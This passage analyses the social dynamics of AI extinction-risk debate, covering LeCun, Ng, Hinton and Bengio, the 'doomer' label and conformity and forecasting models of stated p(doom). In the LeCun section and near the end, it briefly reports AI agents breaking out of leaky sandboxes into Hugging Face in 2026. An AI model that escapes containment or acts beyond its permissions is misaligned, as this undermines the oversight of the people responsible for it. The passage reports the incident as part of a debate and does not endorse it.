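Later in May 2023, Hinton and Bengio were the lead signatories of a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to Obsolete, hundreds of researchers and public figures signed, including Sam Altman and the heads of other leading AI companies. Critics could no longer say that only outsiders took extinction seriously. Like the employees' statement of July 2026, this one gave no probability, so people with very different estimates could sign it.

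A year later Bengio wrote that people were no longer "systematically" ridiculing extreme risks, though they still didn't take them seriously enough. *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* also reports that some people had asked him to stop talking about catastrophe because it took attention away from the harm AI was already doing to human rights. Someone could make this request and still think Bengio's estimate was correct, because the request is a judgement about where public attention should go. But it would also make one side of a factual question harder to hear. Bengio replied that nobody tells climate campaigners to be quiet for the sake of children in forced labour, and that he would understand the request if its supporters had a strong argument that catastrophe was impossible.

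He gave a similar answer to people who compare worry about AI with Pascal's wager, in which an infinite loss is supposed to justify acting on any probability, however tiny. He pointed out that AI researchers in a 2023 survey gave extinction-level harm a median probability of 5%, which isn't tiny.

### Ng on the rewards for alarm

Ng returned to the subject in a Halloween letter to readers of his newsletter. In The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*, he asks why people who know a lot about AI warn of dangers that he considers closer to science fiction than to science. His answer begins with direct incentives:

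- Large AI companies may want governments to regulate their competitors, including developers who release their models openly.
- Entrepreneurs can attract investors by implying that a technology able to destroy the world must be worth a lot.
- Frightening claims are a cheap way to get attention.
- Companies and legislators can present themselves as saviours.
- New rules create customers for businesses that help companies comply with them.

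Most of these incentives apply to companies and politicians, so they explain little about a professor with a secure job or a researcher who leaves a company to warn people about it. Ng's next point could apply to anyone. He says he has seen people begin with mild statements about AI, receive "a little positive feedback" such as attention or praise, and become more alarmist over time. After a few steps, they feel obliged to stay consistent with their earlier statements and keep going.

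Ng is directly claiming that praise changes what people say. This is plausible, but he doesn't name anyone or say how many people he has watched, and people might also have become more alarmed because AI kept improving. One could separate the two explanations by taking researchers who started with similar estimates and comparing those who became famous for their warnings with those who went unnoticed. Both groups would have seen the same progress, so if only the famous ones became more pessimistic, that would be good evidence for Ng's claim.

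Neither Bengio nor Hinton fits Ng's account of how alarm begins. Both say they changed their minds while working on technical problems or testing chatbots, before they had an audience for their fears. Praise could have strengthened their views later. But the desire to stay consistent should affect sceptics too, and Ng had been mocking fears of extinction for years when he wrote his letter.

Ng writes that the motives behind "any specific person's actions are hard to guess", so he prefers to argue about policies on their merits. He also discloses his own interest as a strong supporter of open source. By his own standard, the letter can't show that a particular pessimist is insincere. Ng assumes that the danger is unrealistic without arguing for it, then explains why people believe otherwise. Readers who think the danger is real will find his list of incentives much less interesting.

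### LeCun's arguments and insults

LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist and now chairs AMI Labs, has been more combative than Ng. *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023) quotes him calling the threat "preposterously ridiculous". According to TechSpot, he later told the Wall Street Journal that it was "complete B.S."

There are several arguments behind the rude words. LeCun told Toronto Life that AI systems won't have destructive drives unless people build them in, and that he can't see why anyone would. He also thinks that language models, the technology behind chatbots, are essentially a dead end. In a talk reported by Brown University (2026), he said that planning requires a "world model", which predicts what will happen after an action, and that building one will take a new approach that doesn't depend on huge amounts of text.

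Hinton disagrees with Yann LeCun about what chatbots understand. In an exchange quoted in Marginal Revolution's *What does Geoffrey Hinton believe about AGI existential risk?* (2023), an interviewer asked Hinton for the strongest argument against his own position, and he answered, "Yann thinks its rubbish." He then rejected LeCun's belief that a system has to act on the physical world to understand it, since astrophysicists can't act on black holes. Hinton can be rude too. Nick Frosst, his first employee at Google Brain in Toronto, thinks language models only predict the next word and can't "go rogue". Hinton called a similar argument as stupid as saying that people are made of bits of the animals they eat. All three men gave reasons the others could answer, so "rubbish" and "stupid" don't make their dispute a sanction.

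LeCun has also had to contend with new evidence. He said in May 2026 that AI was "still not very good at reasoning" (Axios, *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age*, 2026). By October, he was making exceptions for mathematics and software development, saying in Seoul that in other fields current AI mostly reproduces knowledge people have already accumulated (박, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, 2026). These are large exceptions, because bad reasoning is especially easy to catch in both subjects. He still called an AI takeover science fiction, arguing that today's systems aren't clever enough and that progress is too gradual for an all-powerful AI to appear suddenly. This argument doesn't answer Duvenaud, who expects people to hand over one decision after another to machines until people have little power left.

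In September 2026 LeCun also told Forlini why he thought OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face that summer. He said that they had done "exactly what they've been asked to do", and that the sandboxes meant to contain them were "leaky and horribly designed". Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reports that he considered such incidents "totally preventable". Engineers can investigate this claim, and it would look much weaker if agents escaped from a well-designed sandbox. A pessimist might even accept it and become more worried, since a company that can't contain today's agents may also fail to contain cleverer ones.

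In the same interview, LeCun called Amodei "completely deluded" and "crazy", described effective altruism as "super toxic", and said its adherents in AI companies suffered from "paranoia". "Apparently people are having mental issues," he added. The *Financial Times* had reported that distressed staff at several AI companies and the UK's AI Security Institute had sought counselling or taken time off because they feared their work could cause serious harm. People can be distressed by a real danger, so their distress is not evidence for or against their views.

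One way to separate judgement from sanction is to remove the insults and see whether an argument remains. LeCun's point about sandboxes is the same without the word "horribly", but his remarks about Amodei contain no argument about AI once "deluded" and "crazy" are removed, so they can only lower Amodei's standing. LeCun may also be reacting more to a movement than to an estimate of risk. Bengio fears a similar catastrophe, but in 2024, after numerous public debates, he still called LeCun his friend.

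Critics also disagree about whether alarm benefits AI companies. In May LeCun told Axios that people should ignore AI chief executives, who gain from making their products sound powerful. In the interview with Forlini, he said their talk of AI killing everyone was "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". Both could be true if the talk impresses investors and frightens customers, but then companies would have a mixed incentive to use it. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, denied that the fear was a marketing stunt. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers chose their words for the press "to sound sensible" and expressed more fear in private. If so, they expected to lose respect by sounding alarmed, much as Yudkowsky had suspected of people in polite company.

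LeCun also complains that pessimists' warnings do harm. He told Axios that a small proportion of high school students were depressed because they had read that AI would cause human extinction. In 2023, a mother in Oxfordshire had written to Hinton that her daughter hadn't slept for four days after reading his warnings. He answered that the future was very uncertain and that bright people were working on the problem. He admitted that speaking out had many bad effects, but said that staying silent would be irresponsible given what he believed. The teenagers' suffering is a good reason for pessimists to be careful about what they say and how, but it can't settle the argument, because whether to frighten teenagers depends partly on whether the danger is real.

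### Soares's advice to speak without shame

Nate Soares thinks pessimists bring some of the ridicule on themselves. *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025) argues that listeners pick up on social cues, so they treat the belief that AI could kill everyone as shameful if the speaker seems ashamed of it, and are more likely to take it seriously if she treats the threat as obvious and serious. Soares objects to people who think superintelligence is the main danger but talk only about terrorists using AI to make weapons, though he isn't asking anyone to be impolite.

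Soares's evidence comes mainly from people he approached about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Of about seven national security professionals, five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one said they had no time. Soares acknowledged that famous strangers mostly didn't reply, and that most elected officials and most people who work in AI declined to comment. His advice is therefore least well supported for people in mainstream machine learning, who, unlike a retired official, have to worry about how conference reviewers and AI colleagues will react if they praise the book.

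Soares also described disagreeing with a friend about the failure of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required AI companies to file safety reports. The friend, who had helped draft the bill, thought it was slightly too controversial. Soares thought its supporters had hidden their real fear, so politicians took the bill for ordinary business regulation. He admitted that each of them could fit the same events to the view they already held.

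One commenter, who disagreed with Soares about a lot, accepted a weaker form of the advice. A speaker can choose a claim she is confident about, such as that the risk is real and deserves more work, and state it without embarrassment. Another agreed that speakers shouldn't sound ashamed, but thought it was usually a mistake to treat a belief as obvious when the audience doesn't share it. Listeners may wonder whether the speaker thinks they are idiots, and feel less able to ask for her reasons. The second commenter is probably right about machine learning conferences, where many people have heard the arguments and rejected them. A speaker who seems not to know this will sound naive about her audience.

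Soares also suggests asking dismissive people what they know that Nobel laureates, heads of AI companies and the most cited researchers don't. It's a fair reply to someone who says only cranks are worried. But it appeals to status, as the "weird nerds" remark did, and it wouldn't persuade LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio.

### The word "doomer" in 2026

In the early hours of 10 April 2026, somebody threw a firebomb at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested a 20-year-old, Daniel Moreno-Gama, outside OpenAI's headquarters, and federal officials alleged that he was carrying a document about humanity's "impending extinction" by AI. In *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman*, Lozano and Oyekanmi (2026) covered the case in Fortune under a headline that called him "a 20-year-old AI doomer".

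Two days after the attack, the White House AI adviser Sriram Krishnan wrote that "the doomers need to take a serious look at what they have helped incite". People replied that AI executives had often warned of disaster themselves, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026). Agustín Covarrubias, co-director of Kairos, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on AI risks, called the attack horrifying and thought it was wrong to blame the AI safety community. But he also said that people could misread arguments about such high stakes as justifying extreme action, so preventing radicalisation had to be an "ongoing effort".

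Covarrubias and Krishnan both discussed whether warnings could lead to violence, which is a reasonable question. But Krishnan used a word that covers a violent man, a campaigner who opposes violence and a researcher who has never been to a protest. Moreno-Gama had reportedly posted 34 messages on a public server run by the campaign group PauseAI. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that the group condemned the attack unequivocally, while many of the people who cheered it online seemed to be outside the AI world.

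AI safety organisations also penalise violent language. The Center for AI Safety had earlier parted ways with its new director of public engagement, John Sherman, after clips emerged of him saying that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. Sherman said he regretted the remark. His employer was punishing what sounded like incitement, which people can avoid whatever their p(doom).

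By autumn, critics with very different politics were using "doomer" for different things. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) uses it almost as the name of a party in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, where he calls Coxon an apparent "card-carrying member" and says that each cry of doom brings more investment to the AI companies. He also argues that even a superintelligent AI that wanted power would need some way to kill everyone, and says he has never seen a pessimist explain this step well. Bender, Hanna and Muldowney (2026), in *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism*, think doomers and AI's boosters are "two sides of the same coin" because both believe that powerful, autonomous AI is inevitable. Amodei uses "doomerism" for the belief that disaster is inevitable, which someone who puts the chance of disaster at 20% doesn't hold.

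The word "doomer" is useful when a critic means a real network of people with shared funders and a shared strategy, as Marcus often does, but it's much less useful in an argument about probability. When someone who warns about AI is called a doomer, listeners learn which side she is supposed to be on, but not her probability estimate or her reasons. She may then find it harder to change her mind, because lowering her estimate would look like deserting her side.

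People also attacked Coxon in ways that had nothing to do with his reasons. Marcus defended him against false claims about how long he had worked at Anthropic and against a thread that called him a Democratic operative without real evidence. These attacks are clearly social sanctions, though Marcus thought they came mainly from the political right, not from machine learning researchers. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, argues that AI industry insiders and political groups were promoting the campaign against people who warn about AI. He accepts that well-funded groups were also spreading the warnings and deserve scrutiny too.

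The label "alarmist" clearly became more common in 2026 and more useful in politics, especially once people could connect it to an attempted murder. Within machine learning, it may have become less embarrassing. When Hubinger publicly agreed with Coxon, OpenAI's chief scientist said something similar, according to Marcus. Forlini describes LeCun as the only one of the three Turing Award winners who isn't deeply concerned. A student who worries about extinction can now point to leading figures at the companies she might want to work for. Duvenaud's students could hardly have done that in 2021. Still, nobody seems to have asked hiring committees or conference reviewers whether they think less of a colleague with a high p(doom), and they could have become more tolerant of a 10% estimate but not of a 90% one.

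Sceptics now have a label too, "deniers". In September, *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026) told readers of *The Nation* to be afraid and to regulate aggressively. Scott Alexander challenged the psychologist Steven Pinker to a public debate with money at stake, but Pinker declined because he thinks competitive debates are a poor way to find the truth. He instead wrote a long reply, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026), which tried to separate AI safety from AI doom. Pinker disputes a forecast, but the word "denier" suggests that a sceptic like him is refusing to accept an established fact, such as that the climate is warming.

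## How could the wish for standing change the number a person states?

Someone who wants her colleagues' respect has to guess which number will earn it. Psychologists have studied the related question of whether people look more competent when they are negative, cynical or very sure of themselves. None of the experiments involved AI researchers or p(doom) estimates, so they can make an effect on those estimates plausible but can't show that it happens.

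### Who looks competent

In *Brilliant but Cruel* (1983), the psychologist Teresa Amabile reported two studies of how people judge book reviewers. She used reviews from the *New York Times* and edited some to create positive and negative versions that were otherwise equivalent. Readers thought the negative reviewers were more intelligent, competent and expert, even when independent judges had rated the positive review as better and more forceful. Readers also found the negative reviewers less likeable.

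A year earlier, Amabile and a colleague had found that people judged others' work more harshly when experimenters made them feel intellectually insecure, or when they expected a higher-status audience. Justin Berg, who describes both papers in a chapter of *Creativity at Work* (Reiter-Palmon, Fisher and Mueller, 2020), concludes that insecure people have a "cruelty incentive", because tearing down an idea makes them look clever and takes much less effort than having a good one. If researchers at a gloomy retreat behave this way, an insecure newcomer could gain more by explaining why a safety plan will fail than by proposing one.

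Harsh judges aren't always accurate. Berg asked circus professionals to predict how audiences would respond to new acts. Managers were harsher than the people who create acts, but they were worse at predicting which of other people's acts would succeed, and no better than the public. Creators did overrate their own acts, though. A circus can survive a few flops, but people who think humanity will get only one chance to align a superintelligence have a good reason to be harsher.

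Shoppers react differently from Amabile's readers. Kim and Goodman (2023) ran twelve studies of consumer reviews for *Are Critics More Credible* and found that negative reviewers usually seemed less credible than positive ones. In the first study, 347 students read a review that gave a blender either one star or five. On average, they rated the negative reviewer's credibility at 3.60 and the positive reviewer's at 4.31, a gap of about 0.7 standard deviations. Kim and Goodman think people distrust negative reviewers because they expect reviews to be positive, as most are.

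They tested this explanation by changing what readers expected. For batteries and chocolates, which people expect to be good, negative reviewers scored 3.94 and positive ones 4.61. For public parking and the office that issues driving licences, which people expect to be bad, the scores were nearly the same, at 4.21 and 4.24.

If doom estimates work similarly, a pessimist would lose credibility at a conference where most people are hopeful but not on a forum where most people are worried. However, when readers expected the worst, negative reviewers only stopped being less credible than positive ones and didn't become more credible. Amabile did find that negative reviewers were rated higher, but she asked about intelligence and expertise. Credibility also includes trustworthiness, so a listener could easily think that a pessimist is brilliant without trusting her number.

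Many people also associate a dark view of human nature with intelligence. In *The cynical genius illusion*, Stavrova and Ehlebracht (2019) described a cynic and an idealist to 195 online participants. The cynic thought most people would lie or cheat if they could gain by it, while the idealist trusted people. Participants chose which of the two would do better at various tasks. On average, they chose the cynic for 70% of the intellectual tasks and abilities, such as solving a maths problem, but for only 6% of the social tasks, such as cheering up a lovesick teenager.

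The researchers worried that the word "idealistic" might suggest naivety, so in a second study they called the trusting person's views "positive" and dropped the social tasks. The cynic's share of the intellectual tasks fell to 56%. Much of the cynic's apparent intelligence may therefore have come from the word "idealistic" making the other person sound foolish. The word "optimist" could also make someone with a low p(doom) sound foolish.

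The participants were also wrong about cynics. Among 9,197 German adults, those who did better on tests of reasoning, reading, mathematics and similar skills tended to be less cynical (a correlation of −0.25). Data on 192,115 people in 30 countries showed a similar pattern, and the most competent people tended to be cynical only where corruption or weak courts gave them reason to be. These results show that people in several countries can share a mistaken idea of how intelligent people talk. They don't mean that pessimists about AI are less able, because a person can trust her neighbours and still expect AI to kill them.

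Confidence may earn status too. Anderson, Brion, Moore and colleagues (2012) reported six studies in *A status-enhancement account of overconfidence*. In three of them, people who overrated their own ability gained higher status, in both short-lived and longer-lasting groups. In another, people who wanted status more were also more overconfident. Mayiwar and colleagues (2026) repeated that study in *Desire for status is positively associated with overconfidence* and found the same link. A person one standard deviation higher in desire for status was about 0.19 standard deviations higher in overconfidence, or 0.31 using a different measure of desire for status.

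Mayiwar and colleagues then tested whether wanting status *causes* overconfidence by putting some people in a competitive setting and others in a cooperative one. Competition made people want status more, and those who wanted it more were more overconfident, but the setting had no direct effect on overconfidence. The experiment therefore leaves the causal claim in doubt.

Kennedy, Anderson and Moore (2013), in *When overconfidence is revealed to others*, pointed out that the 2012 studies took place where others were unlikely to discover how good overconfident people really were. In their own experiments, group members still thought well of people after learning that they had been overconfident. This bears on p(doom) because critics of an estimate may wait decades to learn who was right. But overconfidence in these studies means thinking you are better at a task than you are, which people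 can do whatever their p(doom). If confidence does earn respect, it favors people who state 99% or 0.1% without hesitation over those who say "somewhere between 5% and 50%".

### Moving towards the group

The simplest way for status to change a stated number is through conformity. Imagine a speaker who dislikes misreporting her belief but also dislikes standing out. Call her belief *b*, the group's norm *n* and the number she reports *r*. She chooses *r* to make the following sum as small as possible:

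(*r* − *b*)² + *w*(*r* − *n*)²

The first term is the discomfort of departing from what she believes, and the second is the cost of departing from the norm. The weight *w* is how much she cares about the second compared with the first. The sum is smallest where its derivative is zero, which means 2(*r* − *b*) + 2*w*(*r* − *n*) = 0. Rearranging this gives

*r* = (*b* + *wn*)/(1 + *w*).

If *w* is 0.25, the researcher who believes 30% says (30 + 20)/1.25, or 40%, in a group whose norm is 80%. In a group whose norm is 5%, she says (30 + 1.25)/1.25, or 25%. She moves a fifth of the way towards each group's norm, so the same belief produces two answers 15 points apart.

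An observer who knew both norms could work out the speaker's belief from her two answers, provided that the speaker cared equally about both groups. Her answers differ by 15 points and the norms by 75, so she must be moving a fifth of the way from her belief toward each group's norm, which makes *w* 0.25 and her belief 30%. With only one answer, the observer couldn't tell whether she believed 30% and was conforming or sincerely believed 40%. If nobody could trace her answers to her, *w* would fall to zero and she would say 30% to both groups.

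Whether conformity makes a group more pessimistic depends on what its members conform to. Five people who privately put p(doom) at 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%, and who each move a fifth of the way towards the group's average, will say 14%, 22%, 30%, 38% and 46%. The range narrows, but the average is still 30%. If they instead move a fifth of the way towards a respected leader who says 80%, they will say 24%, 32%, 40%, 48% and 56%, and the average rises to 40%. Someone who claims that conformity has inflated p(doom) on a forum therefore needs to show that members shift their answers towards a number above the average of their private estimates, such as Yudkowsky's.

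This formula simplifies an idea in the economist Douglas Bernheim's *A Theory of Conformity* (1994). In Bernheim's model, people conform because they care what others infer about their character from their actions. When status matters enough, even a small departure from the norm makes others suspect that someone is an outlier, so many people with different private views behave the same way. A few with extreme views give up on approval and don't conform.

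Bernheim's theory implies that the p(doom) figures people state would cluster at one number, with few just above or below it and some far away. Many moderately worried people on the EA Forum say 5%, which could be such a cluster, but 5% is also a handy round number for "can't rule it out".

### Exaggerating for readers who discount

The commenter under Sempere's essay who had settled near 5% by discounting more worried experts saw that this habit could backfire. If outsiders always discount what people in the Bay Area say, those people have an incentive to state increasingly extreme probabilities to move outsiders closer to what the Bay Area considers the truth. Another reader agreed that the incentive could exist but didn't see people acting on it.

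Suppose readers halve every probability of doom they hear. A speaker who wants them to believe 40% has to say 80%, and one who wants them to believe 50% has to say 100%. No speaker can get them above 50%, because a probability can't exceed 100%. A person who believes 60% and one who believes 95% would both have to say 100%, and readers would conclude that both believe 50%.

Exaggeration also hurts honest people. Readers who suspect that speakers are doubling their numbers will keep halving them, so when a newcomer truthfully says 40%, they will think the newcomer believes 20%. If readers grow more suspicious and divide by four, nobody can convey a belief above 25%, even by saying 100%.

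If readers halve the probability a speaker states, she cannot leave them above 50%. They might instead divide the odds by four, which would turn 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, into an even chance. If she wants to leave them at 80%, she can then say 94%, or odds of about 16 to 1. She can always offset this kind of discount, though leaving readers nearly certain requires stating a number even closer to 100%.

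A speaker may do all this to influence other people's beliefs rather than to win admiration. She may believe the higher number and exaggerate only so that her audience takes the risk as seriously as she does, and she might accept some ridicule to achieve that.

Comparing the numbers a person gives to different audiences makes it possible to tell exaggeration from conformity. A pessimist who conforms will give a lower number to sceptical outsiders than to her friends. If she exaggerates because she expects listeners to discount her number, she will give outsiders a higher one, since her friends already trust her. Jacob Coxon claims that AI executives tone down their fears for the press, which, if he is right, fits conformity better.

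### When forecasters herd and when they exaggerate

In *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting* (2006), the economists Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen compared two situations, one in which forecasters want clients to think they are well informed and one in which they compete for a prize.

Forecasters who want to look well informed may move towards the consensus. Imagine an economist whose profession expects inflation of 2% and whose own research points to 6%. She trusts the two equally, so her honest forecast is 4%. If she announces 4%, clients who assume she is honest can work out that her research pointed to 6%, and they will think highly of it if inflation turns out close to 6%. But she expects inflation of about 4%, so she would prefer clients to think her research pointed to 4%. She therefore announces 3%, halfway between 4% and the consensus.

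Clients who understand the economist's incentive won't take her 3% forecast literally. Ottaviani and Sørensen found that if clients correctly anticipate this behaviour, forecasts are no longer biased towards the consensus on average, but they become less precise. The economist can credibly tell clients that inflation will be "high" or "low", but not the exact rate she expects.

A winner-takes-all contest has the opposite effect. Suppose 19 rivals have announced 3%, which has an 80% chance of being the closest forecast. If the economist joins them, she has an 80% chance of winning a twentieth of the prize, or 4% of it on average. If she alone announces 6%, which has a 10% chance of being closest, she wins 10% of the prize on average. She does better with the less likely forecast because she wouldn't have to share the prize.

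Herding and a contest to stand out could both exist in AI safety. A junior researcher who wants a job may state an estimate close to those of her future colleagues. Herding of this kind makes a group's stated estimates more alike than its members' private beliefs. A writer who wants to be remembered as the one person who saw what was coming may instead state a more extreme estimate than anyone else, and a contest among such writers spreads stated estimates further apart than their beliefs.

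But people can't use the outcome of a p(doom) forecast to decide which forecasters to respect. If humanity goes extinct, nobody will be left to credit those who predicted it, and if humanity survives, that won't prove that someone who said 30% was wrong. People may instead judge forecasters by whether they agree with people already trusted, which encourages herding, or by whether they sound original, which encourages exaggeration. The theory applies better to predictions about when AI will be able to do a particular task, because people can eventually score those.

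### Hidden views and tainted advice

The economist Timur Kuran introduced the term "preference falsification" and developed the idea in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995). He argued that a person speaking in public weighs the effect on her reputation against the satisfaction of saying what she thinks. Because that effect depends on what others are saying, a group can stay silent about an opinion that many of its members hold.

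For example, ten members of a forum might privately put p(doom) below 1%. One of them will say so as soon as one other person has, another will wait for two people, another for three, and so on up to ten. Nobody speaks, and everyone seems worried. Then a newcomer says "below 1%". The member who was waiting for one person now speaks, which is enough for the member who was waiting for two, and soon all ten have spoken. Opinion on the forum seems to have changed suddenly, though nobody has changed their mind.

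If titotal is right that some effective altruists secretly suspect AI risk is nonsense, a few open sceptics on the EA Forum could prompt others to speak up. Vasco Grilo and titotal have expressed extreme scepticism there under their usual names, but this doesn't seem to have led many others to do the same. Either there are fewer hidden sceptics than titotal thinks, or they need to see more people speak up before they will.

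The same process could hide pessimists in mainstream machine learning. When hundreds of people signed the statement on extinction in May 2023, some may have been admitting to an old fear because Hinton and Bengio had made it safer to do so. Others had become afraid only after seeing what ChatGPT could do. Kuran's theory could explain a sudden change in public opinion, but so could new evidence that reaches everyone at once.

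In Kuran's theory, people hide their views to avoid disapproval. In *Political Correctness* (2001), the economist Stephen Morris showed that an adviser may lie even if she cares only about giving useful advice. She needs the listener to trust her next time, so she avoids saying anything that suggests a hidden agenda.

Suppose a government consults experts about whether a new AI system is safe. Eight in ten are honest, and they find half of such systems safe. The other two secretly work for the industry and always say "safe". On average, then, six in ten experts say "safe", of whom four are honest and two are lobbyists. When an honest expert says "safe", the government's estimate of the chance that she is a lobbyist rises from 20% to 33%. If she says "dangerous", it falls to zero.

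An adviser may call a safe system dangerous so that the government will listen to her when a more important question comes up. If every well-meaning adviser does this, only lobbyists say "safe", and the government learns nothing about AI from its advisers, even though most of them want to help. The reverse can happen at a company where a few employees call every model dangerous. A researcher who has found a real danger may keep quiet so that managers don't dismiss her as one of the "radical troublemakers" that Neel Nanda worried about.

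Morris's argument implies that this kind of lying should disappear when an adviser has no future influence to protect, such as when she is about to retire. Hinton began to speak freely after leaving Google at 75, which fits, though he may also have become more worried at about that time. The argument also implies that a view becomes harder to express honestly as more people with an obvious motive adopt it. When the founders of Mechanize argue that AI is unlikely to kill everyone, they may make it slightly harder for a disinterested researcher to say the same.

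### Raising the number to change what people do

One person who replied to Kaj Sotala's worry about posting good news thought that some LessWrong users might "distort the Map" to make up for other people's bad steering. In the commenter's analogy, a driver who keeps drifting east of the destination should correct the steering and leave the map alone. But a passenger on a bus driven by "insane east-drifting monkeys", with no access to the wheel, might be tempted to redraw the monkeys' map so that the bus ends up in the right place.

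On this view, p(doom) is a belief about the world. Someone who thinks a 20% risk should make AI companies stop, but sees them carry on, could be tempted to talk as if the risk were 60%. The commenter thought people might do this without realising it, didn't defend it, and wasn't sure what to do about it. The reply was a guess about other users' motives and gave no example of anyone who had done this.

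If the guess is right, a pessimist's stated number should depend on how recklessly she thinks AI companies are behaving, even when their behaviour doesn't affect the risk. In practice their behaviour nearly always affects the risk, because a careless company is more likely to build something dangerous, so an honest forecaster would also raise her estimate when she sees carelessness. To test the guess, one would have to ask her about a risk that doesn't depend on the companies' care, such as the chance of catastrophe if a given system already exists and has escaped.

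A campaigner for a pause in AI development argued on the EA Forum that much of the traditional AI safety community is libertarian and dislikes restrictions on technology. She thinks its members need AI to be uniquely dangerous to justify making an exception for it, and that this is one reason many of them put p(doom) above 90%. She doesn't share their politics and considers a 5% chance of extinction or catastrophe more than enough for a pause, so she feels no need for a higher number.

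Her argument depends on how likely a person thinks disaster must be before the government should intervene. A libertarian who sets that threshold at 50%, but already wants the government to intervene, has a motive to believe the probability is above 50%. Someone with a threshold of 5% has no such motive to go that high. Among people who want regulation, then, libertarians should have higher estimates on average.

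That pattern would also appear if everyone were honest. A libertarian with a p(doom) of 20% and a threshold of 50% for supporting regulation wouldn't support it, so she wouldn't be in the comparison. The libertarians who do support it would all have high estimates, because only a high estimate could have persuaded them. To identify distortion, one would have to show that people's estimates rise *after* they decide they want regulation.

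Someone who had worked in AI safety for several years, outside the Bay Area, didn't recognise the campaigner's description. They had often heard that even a 1%, 5% or 10% chance of catastrophe justifies taking AI very seriously, and couldn't find anyone arguing that a risk of 10–25% would be too small to act on. The campaigner answered that a wider circle of people would give more low estimates, but that many still assumed, openly or not, that only an existential risk could justify intervening. Neither of them gave a count, but the objection is strong, because people who already think a 5% risk is enough to justify action gain no extra justification by saying 90%.

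### Admitting a mistake

Pessimists often say they would love to be wrong. The EA Forum user Violet Hour accepts that they would, but distinguishes two ways of being wrong. A person who said 80% might learn that the world got lucky and that 80% was a reasonable estimate at the time, which would be a relief. Or she might learn that she had reasoned badly and never had good grounds for 80%. If she prides herself on careful thinking, this could be very painful, even though it is also good news about the future.

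Hopeful evidence can also hurt a pessimist because it may imply that her projects were less worthwhile than she thought, or that her community is less effective. Violet Hour concludes that even a pessimistic belief can be "convenient". Someone replied that people's reputations or careers may also be tied to the belief, and that they may resist good news emotionally while sincerely hoping for it.

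Violet Hour added that pessimists aren't generally more likely to reason badly, and that there are plenty of incentives to hold more optimistic views. The post claimed only that a pessimist who has made a mistake may not welcome the person who points it out. An optimist at an AI company can likewise be unreceptive to bad news.

A small bias of this kind can have a large effect over time. Suppose a researcher starts with a 50% probability of doom and then meets ten equally strong pieces of evidence. Five should double the odds of doom and five should halve them, so she should end at 50%. If she gives each hopeful piece half its proper weight, measured in log odds, she will end at about 85%. An optimist who starts at the same point and gives the alarming pieces half their weight will end at about 15%. Both can describe the evidence accurately and be honest about their conclusions.

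The wish to be consistent differs from conformity because the pressure comes from a person's own past statements. She would probably be slower to change her mind if she had published her estimate, built a career on it or been praised for it, and moving to another group probably wouldn't help much. Andrew Ng thinks a similar wish leads speakers who are praised to make more extreme claims. Violet Hour's argument explains only why people don't return to more moderate ones.

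Violet Hour also gives a candid example of how the fear of looking foolish might affect an estimate. In a separate post, Violet Hour split the chance that transformative AI leads to extinction into three estimates: a 98% chance that people would build superhuman AI with goals of its own, a 7% chance that its values would mean extinction if it got its way, and an 83% chance that it could get its way. Multiplying these gives about 6%. Violet Hour warned readers not to take the numbers seriously.

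Violet Hour found the existing stories of AI takeover unsatisfying, but wasn't sure how much the 83% reflected a wish to avoid the hubris of saying that a very capable AI couldn't kill us and then being killed by one. If that wish had raised the figure from 50%, the final estimate would have been about 3.4% without it. Fear of embarrassment can thus affect one step of a calculation in a way that the person doing it can barely detect.

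### Fear instead of status

In *Consider chilling out in 2028*, the LessWrong contributor Valentine explains talk of doom very differently. Valentine thinks the danger from AI is real but suspects that much of the desperation about it comes from old emotional pain. Some very bright people may have been hurt so early in life that they experience the pain as a fact about the world. Valentine compares their descriptions of how terrible everything is to the crying of an infant who wants to be held.

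If many people in such pain meet, each confirms the others' horror. This feels a little like comfort, but it doesn't reach the original pain, so they have to cry louder. The group moves towards "consensus on doom" without anyone trying to impress anyone. Valentine compares the result to a Shepard tone, a repeating sound that seems to rise forever, because the catastrophe always seems to be getting closer but is still imminent a few years later.

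Valentine isn't sure this is happening and admits it would be hard to disprove. Most of the evidence is personal. Valentine remembers rationalist parties in the 2010s where conversation kept drifting to subjects like infinite torture. At a retreat in about 2015, Valentine tried to explain to a stranger that humanity was ignoring its real problems. When the stranger said he didn't follow all of it but that Valentine seemed upset, and offered a hug, Valentine burst into tears.

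Valentine asked what people should expect to see by 2028 if distress, rather than good judgement, was driving the talk of doom. One sign might be that forecasts of powerful AI repeatedly prove too early, though Valentine thought this test would be slow and noisy. A reader objected that most people he knew with short timelines expected the crucial period to be around 2032–2037, so an uneventful 2028 wouldn't refute them. Another pointed out that a delay is little evidence about how dangerous AI will be. In 2026, AI agents broke into a real company and the heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown, which made an uneventful 2028 less likely.

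Valentine also wondered whether the writers of *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, believed its dates or chose them to frighten readers. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of those writers, answered that he had believed the timeline was that short. He added that a footnote on the front page gave the team's median estimates as somewhat later than 2027. By the time of this exchange in 2025, his own timeline had lengthened by about a year, which he said had been "really nice, psychologically". Someone who needed to keep raising the alarm would be unlikely to move his date back and welcome the change.

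Some other readers agreed with part of the diagnosis. One thought there was "definitely some weird fear driven action" and had decided to take things more calmly to avoid burnout. But a different reader said none of it resonated, because his mood wasn't especially dour and he would work about as hard if his timeline were 15 years longer.

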